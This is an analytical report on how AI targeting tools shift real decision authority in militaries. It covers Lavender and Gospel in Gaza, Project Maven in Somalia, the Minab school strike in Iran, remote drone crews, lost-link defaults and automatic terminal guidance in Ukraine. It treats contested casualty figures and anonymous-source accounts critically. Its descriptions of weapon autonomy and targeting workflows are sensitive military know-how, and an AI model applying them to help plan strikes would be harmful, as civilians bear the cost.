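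The Army treats the effect of AI as an open question. One of its commands asked whether AI improves or degrades disciplined initiative, and Air University's *Mission Command* lists officers' papers that respond. Captain Stephanie Albanese argues that AI will give senior commanders the same information as their subordinates at the same time, which will reduce the need for subordinates to make decisions. Captain Elizabeth McLamb thinks AI can help subordinates evaluate thousands of options, but only if senior commanders explicitly delegate authority to them. These are arguments by officers in training, not findings from units in the field.

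In Germany, Bock and Schmarsow insist that the Bundeswehr must keep *Führen mit Auftrag*, its term for mission command, and that a human must make the final decision. Their reasons are ethical but also practical, since an enemy could predict a fully automatic process. Their principles, like the American ones, favour junior leaders.

The details of the German proposal suggest that AI could instead take decisions away from junior leaders. Once the commander has decided, AI could turn the decision into a plan, adapt it for each participant and distribute information down to company level. Bock and Schmarsow write that working out who does what, when, how, where and why would no longer be the authentic part of leadership, because AI would prepare it. But under mission command (*Führen mit Auftrag*), subordinates decide how to carry out their tasks. If each company receives a method together with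 its task, its commander loses the main freedom that mission command is meant to protect, even though a human made the decision at the top.

In at least one Western army, practice already differs from doctrine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the French Army's observation that "centralising digital tools" and bureaucracy can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". This observation deserves more weight than a forecast because the army is judging its own experience, but it comes without figures.

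### What decides the direction

Five conditions seem to matter most, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Decisions move down when | Decisions move up when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link quality | Links are weak and the unit has its own analysis | Links are fast and reliable | Measured in firms; cases and argument for armies |
| Data access | The unit can examine the underlying data | Only headquarters sees everything | Measured in firms; argument for armies |
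| Political stakes | The effects of a mistake stay local | One strike can widen a war or end a career | Recorded policy changes and interviews |
| Trust | Superiors know their subordinates and tolerate mistakes | Superiors doubt them or fear blame | Doctrine and interviews |
| Defaults | The unit can change thresholds and questions | Headquarters or a supplier fixes them | Argument |

Political stakes can outweigh the technical conditions, as the changes in American strike policy suggest. Trust takes the longest to build and is easy to lose. In a thesis on the Air University list, Major Salvatore Corrado writes that senior commanders watching live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from their expectations. Each intervention makes the subordinate less used to deciding alone, as the former Predator squadron commander feared.

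Control over defaults has received the least attention, and it can cancel the independence that jamming gives a junior leader. Suppose the lieutenant on the refugees' road loses contact with headquarters for a day. No general can interfere, but the tablet still uses the 80 percent threshold that headquarters set last month, ranks targets by headquarters' priorities and answers the questions headquarters chose. An old written order would have a similar effect, but a lieutenant who could read the order and see that it was out of date may not even know that the threshold exists.

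## Who decided on targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

The lieutenant's outdated threshold is an invented example, but officers who approved strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran may have faced a similar problem. Software had helped to find their targets, and a label, a cut-off or an order that someone else had set beforehand may have mattered more than the officers' approval. Neither Israel nor the United States has published records of what the approving officers saw or how long they looked, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, journalists and groups that count civilian deaths.

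### Gaza

Israel's military has used several systems to propose targets in the war that began with Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures. It generates dozens of targets in a day, according to Common Dreams, an American news site that summarised reports by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. A former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics.

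The most detailed account of human review concerns Lavender, a system that marks people as potential targets. The +972 journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover summarises press reports that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets and that the army had used it to order strikes on thousands of them.

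According to Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the machine had chosen someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male, and said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

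Since an officer still approved each strike, the process was at level 5 on the ten-step scale. But the check could remove very few mistakes. It would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked in error, but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group. Abraham's sources knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list.

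The shortage of time was partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The 20 reviewers in the earlier illustration, working ten hours a day, could have given every name 12 minutes and finished in 37 days. That would have slowed the bombing, and a target might have left the house by then. But an officer reviewing a man who was at home did not face the same deadline as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, who had only about a minute because a missile seemed to be coming at them.

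Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the officers' superiors had removed the requirement to check. Removing it is a stronger form of the institutional over-reliance that Kahn and colleagues warned about.

The army also changed who could approve strikes. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, an order on the afternoon of 7 October 2023 gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike thousands of militants and military sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order moved formal authority down the chain of command at about the time that Lavender's lists gave those officers less reason to examine each target.

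The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says the software's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It did not deny that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. Both sides could be right that a human made the decision, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally decided, but they mainly disagree about how much checking came before the approval.

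Abraham's sources had direct knowledge and gave accounts that were damaging to their own side, which makes the accounts more believable. But the sources were anonymous, and the 20-second figure comes from one person describing their own routine. The Guardian's coverage does not fully confirm the story, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

The harm that followed is even harder to attribute. By early April 2024 the war had killed at least 32,975 Palestinians, according to Common Dreams, but there is no public count of how many died in strikes that Lavender or the Gospel had proposed. An army with the same permissive order and a list compiled by hand might also have killed very many civilians, though it would probably have taken much longer to find 37,000 names.

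### Somalia

Project Maven's first software reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. American special forces used it at Baledogle Airbase. This early version was much simpler than today's Maven Smart System and consisted mainly of computer-vision models that picked out people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), published in November 2026 by the British monitoring group Airwars and the American news site The Intercept, examines what happened to civilians afterwards.

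The analysis compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, except deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
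| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, or 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths came from the higher toll per strike. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, because only about 9 of the earlier strikes and a little over 30 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians.

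#### What else changed in 2017

President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017. Before that, American forces could strike only if they were nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let commanders lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The armed forces also began to use private contractors more.

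American strikes had already surged by April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. The earlier period in the comparison therefore covers two policies, while the later period falls entirely under the looser one. More delegation alone could have led to more strikes and therefore more deaths. Maven was also meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it may have added to the increase that the new rules allowed, but the totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

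Comparing Somalia with a country where the rules changed but Maven was not introduced would help, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept article itself acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions from a large sample of cases is "nigh impossible". The lack of disclosure also makes it hard to test the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate, and Shabibi found no evidence for that either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, contains no figures.

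The counts are also uncertain. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the way researchers collected reports may have changed during the later period. The same page puts civilian deaths from the whole American campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, yet the new analysis counts at least 104 in four years. It probably includes alleged strikes that the older estimate leaves out. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* explains that several forces can carry out drone strikes there, so an analysis with broad criteria could wrongly attribute another force's attack to the United States.

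The official figures were much lower and hard to believe. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command accepted responsibility for only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139.

#### Two attacks in detail

The two deaths that Africa Command accepted were those of a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The military first announced that the attack had killed five "terrorists". Its review found that analysts had felt pressure to strike "as quickly as possible", according to 1619 Education, an American teaching project. They disagreed about who was in the target vehicle and even how many passengers it held. A Pentagon investigation later acknowledged that a woman and a child had died (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The strike came four months after Maven reached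 Somalia, but it is not publicly known whether the analysts used it.

Maven's role is clearer in an attack in Syria. During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat said the attack blew off his right arm and killed the two friends who were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

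If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. The ground commander, not Maven, decided to attack, but nobody would have had to make that decision if the software had not drawn attention to the vehicle. Better detection can therefore increase harm even when every detection is correct, because it gives commanders more objects to judge under pressure.

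Manson reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate at detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with the forces, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. His remark suggests that the military tested new software where mistakes would attract less attention.

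No published source gives the time that officers in Somalia spent reviewing a detection, or the rank of the person who approved each strike.

### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds.

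That average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and did much of the work before the war. American officials had been developing potential Iranian targets for years. According to a Washington Post report relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, they added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, each with a large file of intelligence that was sometimes years old. The number of strikes therefore strained the reviewers before the war, when they had to decide which files to update.

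Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the American campaign, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans always make the final decision on what to strike. No public evidence contradicts that, but the final decision is only the last step, and the worst known mistake of the war began much earlier.

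#### The school in Minab

On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian officials have reported at least 175 dead.

The preliminary findings of the military's investigation are still the best account of the cause. The New York Times (2026) reported them on 11 March, citing anonymous officials and people briefed on the investigation. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating the school from the base. Satellite images showed that workers had removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business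 Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation.

None of this changed the entry in the target data. The Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command the entry, which still labeled the building as military. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. They were responsible for checking what they received, and intelligence officers should have compared the old entry with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

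In July CNN added a more serious allegation, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises. Three sources said senior officials, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts about the outdated intelligence. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

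If the CNN account is right, people went ahead despite a software warning that the information was old, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The crew of the Vincennes similarly disregarded the correct altitude on their own consoles. But an alert gives little protection if it appears on hundreds of files at once and nobody has time to act on it.

#### Did AI cause it?

O'Connor writes that several media reports, citing American officials, also blamed over-reliance on AI. The officials who spoke to The New York Times thought this unlikely and believed the strike was probably a common human error. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs, including Anthropic's language model Claude, were at fault. Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

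Both claims could be true, depending on what "over-reliance" means. The officials' account makes it unlikely that an algorithm analyzed the school and misidentified it as a base. But officers could still have trusted an old label more because a modern system displayed it beside current data, or planned so many strikes with Maven's help that they could not verify them all. Old data has caused such errors without AI. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA relied on outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

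AI can make an old weakness more costly, however. Suppose that one entry in every thousand is as outdated as the one for Minab. If nobody checks the entries again, 100 strikes will probably include no such mistake, while 13,000 will include about 13. (The rate is invented.)

Everyone offering these explanations has something to protect. The armed forces have made Maven central to their operations and would find it easier to blame a clerical lapse than the system. Intelligence officials may prefer a story in which commanders ignored their warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that the software it sells was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that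 month. If he did not know, even a supplier's sincere assurances about a particular strike are worth little.

The physical evidence is much firmer. Satellite images and verified video support the finding that an American missile hit the school. The school's fence and playground had been visible from above for about ten years. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but the US military's preliminary findings contradicted him.

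By early December the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to wait until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

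#### The September hearing

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. They were concerned that targeting could become too fast for people to confirm what they are shown.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, shared that worry. He also told Newsweek that leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet the war was still going on in November. Software that ranks targets does not assess whether hitting more of them will achieve anything. That judgement belongs to senior commanders and politicians, and a long list of targets can make it easier for them to put it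 off.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, puts less weight on the moment of decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and says that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features to prevent civilian harm. His account fits Minab better than speed alone does, because the label had been wrong for about a decade and planners had plenty of time to correct it.

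A slower campaign would still have helped if officers had used the extra time to look at recent imagery. Lewis's remedy would have come too late for the children in Minab, but commanders might have learned from a record of earlier errors how many of their old files were wrong.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Gaza | Somalia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Marked people and buildings as targets | Detected people and vehicles in drone video | Combined intelligence and helped select targets |
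| Who approved strikes | Officers, with wider powers for middle ranks from October 2023 | Commanders, at lower echelons from 2017 | Humans, according to Cooper; who approved the Minab strike is not public |
| Review time | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reported harm | At least 32,975 deaths in the whole war by April 2024 | At least 79 civilian deaths in two years | 156 civilian deaths at Minab |
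| Share of harm due to AI | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed |
| Main evidence | Six anonymous intelligence officers | Airwars' counts of alleged strikes and deaths | Anonymous officials, satellite images and video |

People seem to have held formal authority over the strikes in all three campaigns. There is no public evidence that any of these systems launched an attack by itself, so a rule that a human must approve each strike would probably have changed very little.

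It is harder to tell who held real authority. In Gaza, the commanders who waived the checks and the people who decided how readily Lavender would mark someone seem to have held much of it. In the case of the school in Minab, whoever labelled the building as military more than ten years earlier, perhaps correctly, held part of it. If the CNN account is right, so did the senior officials who went ahead despite the warnings. There is too little evidence to say who held it in Somalia, although in the Syrian case the commander on the ground reacted to something that only the software had detected.

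The Israeli and Somali cases also cast doubt on the hope that giving lower-ranking officers more authority will bring more judgement to each decision. In both, superiors let these officers approve more strikes in the same period as they introduced software that found more targets. An officer with local knowledge and a few cases a day might use that authority to refuse a bad strike, but is more likely to approve strikes when hundreds of names are waiting and checking the evidence is optional. Because the orders and the software reinforced each other, it is difficult to say how much harm either would have caused alone.

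Investigators could learn much more from the systems' logs, such as which files an officer opened and for how long, which warnings appeared, and how often the officer rejected a name. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If officers rejected only 1 percent of the names on a list where 10 percent were wrong, they missed at least nine in ten of the errors. Neither Israel nor the United States has published its rejection rate.

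## Who decides when a vehicle no longer carries a crew?

When a piloted aircraft attacks a target, the crew makes the last decision, even after an officer has approved the strike. The crew has to reach the target, recognise it and fire, and a pilot who sees a bus pull up beside it can turn away. An uncrewed system consists of a vehicle with no one aboard, its control station and its data link, so someone or something else has to make those choices.

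A crew makes five main kinds of decision: which route to take, how to evade a threat, whether the object ahead is the intended target, whether to fire, and whether to break off. The table shows who typically makes each one in three arrangements without a crew aboard.

| Decision | Remote piloting | One person directing several vehicles | Software alone after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Pilot at a distant control station | Software, within the task that the person sets | Mission planner, before launch |
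| Evasion | Remote pilot, with a delay | Mostly software | Programmers, if they included any reactions |
| Identification | Remote crew and analysts watching video | Software suggests, the person checks | Whoever marked the target or set the criteria |
| Firing | Remote crew, once a commander authorises it | Software, once the person approves | Whoever allowed or forbade an attack in advance |
| Breaking off | Remote crew | The person, if watching that vehicle | Nobody, unless the program includes a condition for it |

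A drone can move between columns during a single flight. A pilot may steer it for half an hour before software takes over for the last few seconds.

### Remote piloting and the Uruzgan strike

Remote piloting keeps the crew but moves it out of the vehicle. A Predator's pilot and sensor operator, who worked the camera, sat in a control station that could be on another continent. Satellite links added a delay of a second or more, which made it hard to dodge an attack, but the crew could still steer, aim and fire. Other people also received the video and could help identify a target.

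An attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010 shows how many people this can involve in a decision. American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians, which a Predator drone had watched for more than three hours. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23, including two small boys. Major General Timothy McHale led the US military's investigation, which established who had contributed to the decision.

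| People | Location | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Video analysts | Florida | Watched the Predator's video and typed what they saw into a chat |
| Predator crew | Nevada | Followed the convoy and described it by radio |
| Ground force commander, a special forces captain | Uruzgan, several miles from the convoy | Judged the convoy hostile and authorised the attack |
| Command posts | Afghanistan | Had the job of supporting the captain with analysis |
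| Helicopter crews | Near the convoy | Fired, then stopped |

The analysts reported possible children. The Predator crew doubted this and complained that the analysts were too quick to see children. In the radio conversation that followed, the speakers began calling the possible children adolescents, and one said that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous as a man. The captain had also heard about intercepted Taliban radio traffic. He thought the convoy was preparing to attack his team, although by then it was driving away from him.

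McHale blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew, who had played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, disciplined six officers there and asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew.

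The captain held engagement authority, but he knew the convoy mainly from other people's descriptions. The crew in Nevada were not entitled to order the attack, but they had much of the real authority over it because their choice of words largely determined what he thought he was attacking. The analysts saw the passengers most accurately but had the least influence on the outcome, because their messages reached the captain through the crew, whose interpretation those messages contradicted.

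The helicopter crews' actions don't support a simple lesson about distance. The crews were on the scene and still fired, because they relied on the same description as everyone else. But they also broke off the attack after noticing what looked like women among the survivors.

### Does distance improve judgement?

The crews of the Vincennes and of the Patriot battery that destroyed the British Tornado fired within minutes because they expected to be attacked. A remote crew has no reason to fear for its life, so a pilot who is unsure can wait and, at worst, lose the aircraft. An aircraft that can circle for many hours also gives its crew time to see who gets in and out of a vehicle, and specialists can study the same pictures.

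This argument is strong for shots in self-defence, because most of the reason for firing early disappears when no crew is aboard. It is weaker when the crew is protecting someone else. The Predator crew in the Uruzgan case was safe, had more than three hours and could consult a team of analysts. But it believed the soldiers it was supporting on the ground were in danger, and that concern can push a crew towards firing much as fear for itself would.

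Critics of remote operations argue that the crew's view is too narrow. A drone's camera shows a small patch of ground from above, usually without sound, and an infrared picture shows people as pale shapes. The crew cannot question anyone or look around. Three hours of such video may make people more confident in their first interpretation without giving them much new information about who is in the vehicle.

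Critics also object that sharing responsibility lets each person rely on someone else's judgement. In Uruzgan the analysts could leave the decision to the crew, the crew could leave it to the captain, and the captain could assume that people with a better view would have warned him. Extra advisers help only if they can reach the person who decides and feel obliged to object. Each one also adds less if they all look at the same pictures.

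Larry Lewis, the adviser on civilian harm, studied classified data on a larger number of air strikes, carried out in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. That counts heavily against the idea that distance alone makes strikes more careful, but it doesn't prove that distance caused the difference. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, outsiders cannot check the data, and Lewis thought that better training could reduce the difference.

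### Pilots who give tasks instead of steering

Air forces also plan to put uncrewed aircraft under the command of a pilot flying nearby. The American NGAD and European FCAS programmes both aim to have crewed and uncrewed combat aircraft fight as a team, according to the German engineering thesis *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025). The uncrewed aircraft would take on dangerous or tiring work, while pilots would keep control of the mission and ensure that any use of weapons was lawful.

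Dudek points out that these programmes were much clearer about the types of aircraft than about how those aircraft would cooperate. The uncrewed aircraft could act largely on their own and consult the pilot occasionally, work with the pilot as equals, or serve as subordinates. He chose the last, with the pilot as leader of a small formation and the uncrewed aircraft as wingmen.

A fighter pilot cannot steer several other aircraft while flying one, so in Dudek's design the pilot gives each aircraft a task, such as attacking a particular launcher, and software works out how to do it. One piece of software handles the delegation, filling in details the pilot has left open, including what would count as success, and evaluating the result. Another controls the aircraft. The pilot can assign tasks by pressing buttons on a touchscreen, drawing gestures on it, speaking, or looking at an object and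 pressing a physical button.

The software can also warn the pilot of a possible problem with a task and suggest an alternative. This reverses the usual order of decision support, because the pilot has to form an intention before receiving the software's advice, and can then compare the two.

Dudek built the system into a fighter simulator at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and tested it in four studies with German Air Force fighter pilots. Two studies examined the whole system, one compared the ways of assigning tasks, and one examined the criticism function. The results supported the idea that a pilot can command several uncrewed aircraft this way. Pilots benefited from having several ways to assign a task, because the best one depended heavily on the situation.

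Criticism could help pilots notice the system's errors, but each interaction took longer than when the software simply made proposals. Dudek concludes that designers should choose between the two case by case. The trade-off is hardest in a cockpit under attack, where a pilot has the strongest reason to prefer quick proposals and an unnoticed error could do the most damage.

*Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung* (Rudnick, 2024), an earlier thesis from the same university, describes a system for operators who want to intervene in the details. An operator can do anything from assigning a whole task to entering individual waypoints, the map positions that an aircraft flies through, but must state a task first. The software turns it into a plan, and the operator makes detailed changes within that plan. The software therefore still has a record of the flight's purpose when a person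 takes over part of it, and can help to prevent mistakes.

In one experiment, German military pilots used a helicopter simulator in which the commander directed three simulated drones that scouted ahead for safe routes. In another, operators on the ground controlled a real reconnaissance drone. Rudnick found that his guided system improved mission performance compared with one that gave free access to every function. He attributes this mainly to more flexible control and the software's help in avoiding errors.

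These studies are good evidence that people can control vehicles by giving them tasks. They are weaker evidence about who would decide in combat, because nobody in a simulator can be killed and Rudnick's drones carried out reconnaissance, not attacks. Still, the designs show which decisions the pilot would give up. A pilot who orders an attack on a launcher normally leaves the route to software, and may also let it define part of what counts as success. Unless the pilot checks the completed task, the software's interpretation of the order stands.

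### Why a lost link forces an early decision

All these arrangements need a working communications link. When the link fails, the vehicle can no longer receive instructions, but an aircraft in flight still has to go somewhere. Someone must therefore have chosen the vehicle's response beforehand.

The usual choices for an aircraft that loses its link are to circle and wait, fly home, land, or continue with the mission. A circling aircraft uses fuel and is easier to shoot down, while one that lands may end up in enemy hands. Flying home is the cautious choice, but an enemy who learns of the rule can turn back every attack by jamming the link. Continuing with the mission prevents this, but the aircraft's own side can then no longer call off an attack.

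In practice, several people share the decision about how a vehicle responds when its link fails. The manufacturer decides which responses the software offers, an engineer sets the default, and a mission planner keeps or changes it. None of them knows in advance why the link will fail or what will be happening at the time. A hill, a broken antenna and a jammer can all cause the same loss of signal. Rudnick similarly points out that systems developers call autonomous always start with a person who programs a trigger, sets a goal or makes a request.

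He recounts two accidents that involved such decisions. In 2016 a Belgian research institute was testing a Spanish-made drone near the town of Weelde when the radio link failed briefly after take-off. The drone switched to an emergency mode. The link came back and worked for most of the flight, but the operators could not cancel the emergency mode. A second fault in the autopilot software stopped the drone from flying to its emergency landing point. Instead it flew about 110 nautical miles to the south-west, escorted by Belgian and French fighters, and crashed in a field in northern France when it ran out of fuel.

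In the other, simpler accident, an American Global Hawk reconnaissance drone left the tarmac while taxiing in 1999 because someone had mistakenly programmed a taxi speed of 155 knots. A pilot aboard would hardly have tried to taxi at that speed, but the software used the number, which nobody had checked.

The danger of continuing depends greatly on how long the vehicle flies alone. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that in any given minute there is a 1 percent chance that civilians will arrive beside a target. If a drone attacks 20 seconds after the last human check, the chance that they have arrived is about 0.3 percent. After half an hour, it is about 26 percent. A long-range drone such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia uses against Ukraine's power grid, is an extreme case. Dudek describes it as using satellite and inertial navigation to dive onto a target that someone programmed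 in advance, so practically all of a crew's decisions come before launch.

### Automatic final approach in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian attack drones now fly themselves only in the last part of an attack. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Many of them are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link. The link is most likely to fail just before impact, because the drone drops low, where buildings, trees and the ground block the signal, and comes close to any jammer that protects the target.

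Automatic final approach deals with those last seconds. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the screen and marks it. Software stores the object's appearance, searches for it in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the right place in the picture. If the video link fails, the drone's computer still has the camera's images and completes the attack.

The pilot still chooses the route for most of the flight, identifies the target and decides to attack. On the ten-step scale, a person selects the target with little or no help, but the software carries out the final action at level 10 once the link is lost. The decision to break off the attack shifts the most from pilot to software. Without a link, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a soldier raises his hands or a civilian car stops beside the target. The software might also lose the marked object behind smoke and lock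 on to a similar one nearby.

A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach a vehicle that its pilot marked from 500 metres away. Marking the target from further away gives better protection against jamming, but the object is smaller on the screen and more can change before impact. The software's designers choose how early a pilot may mark a target, and in doing so they also decide how good the pilot's identification has to be.

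Autonomous navigation offers a large enough military advantage that armies are unlikely to give it up. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, estimated in 2025 that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Such estimates probably depend on accounts from manufacturers and military units, who have reasons to be enthusiastic, and results will vary with the weather, the target and the jamming. But even a much smaller gain would save many drones, and fewer failed attacks would mean less danger for the pilots who launch them.

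Both armies also use drones that leave the decision to break off with the pilot. These drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and steering commands. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it cannot replace the automatic approach everywhere. Its success shows that an army facing heavy jamming can still choose whether the pilot or the machine decides to break off.

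Automatic final approach differs from software that searches an area and picks its own targets only if the pilot has marked a specific object. If pilots begin to mark a group of trees where they think a vehicle is hiding, and leave the software to find it, the software will also be identifying the target. National weapons policies may treat the two cases differently, but the same camera and computer could be used for both.

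### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is creating a headquarters for uncrewed systems. The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, will have a four-star officer at its head and "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*. A one-year effort, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its leaders, Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, report directly to Hegseth.

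In early December the Autonomous Warfare Command was still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser wrote that the command's mission had official approval. They set deadlines of 31 December for discussing the command's legal powers with Congress and 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee to lead it. They want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

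A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not provide it. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that the bill's passage is in doubt. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expected all the reforms that the Pentagon had announced to take a long time.

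The Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Its commander would therefore be at the same level as the head of Central Command, one step below the defense secretary. Earlier in 2026, Hegseth had told Congress to expect a lower-level sub-unified command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* explains that a sub-unified command belongs to a larger combatant command and reports to its commander. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up a component command.

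The new command's approved mission is to work with industry and the armed forces to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly and at low cost. Reuters also describes its role as building and providing these systems. Its commander's high place in the chain of command does not mean that he or she would order drone attacks around the world. The closest existing model is probably US Special Operations Command, which has its own money for equipment and trains forces that usually fight under a regional commander. If the new command follows that model, engagement authority over a drone in the Middle East would stay with Central Command and the officers below it.

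Southern Command, which covers Latin America, is already setting up its own autonomous warfare command. The U.S. Department of War says this command will itself use uncrewed systems, including against drug cartels, as part of Southern Command's mission. A region could therefore have one headquarters that supplies the drones and another that uses them.

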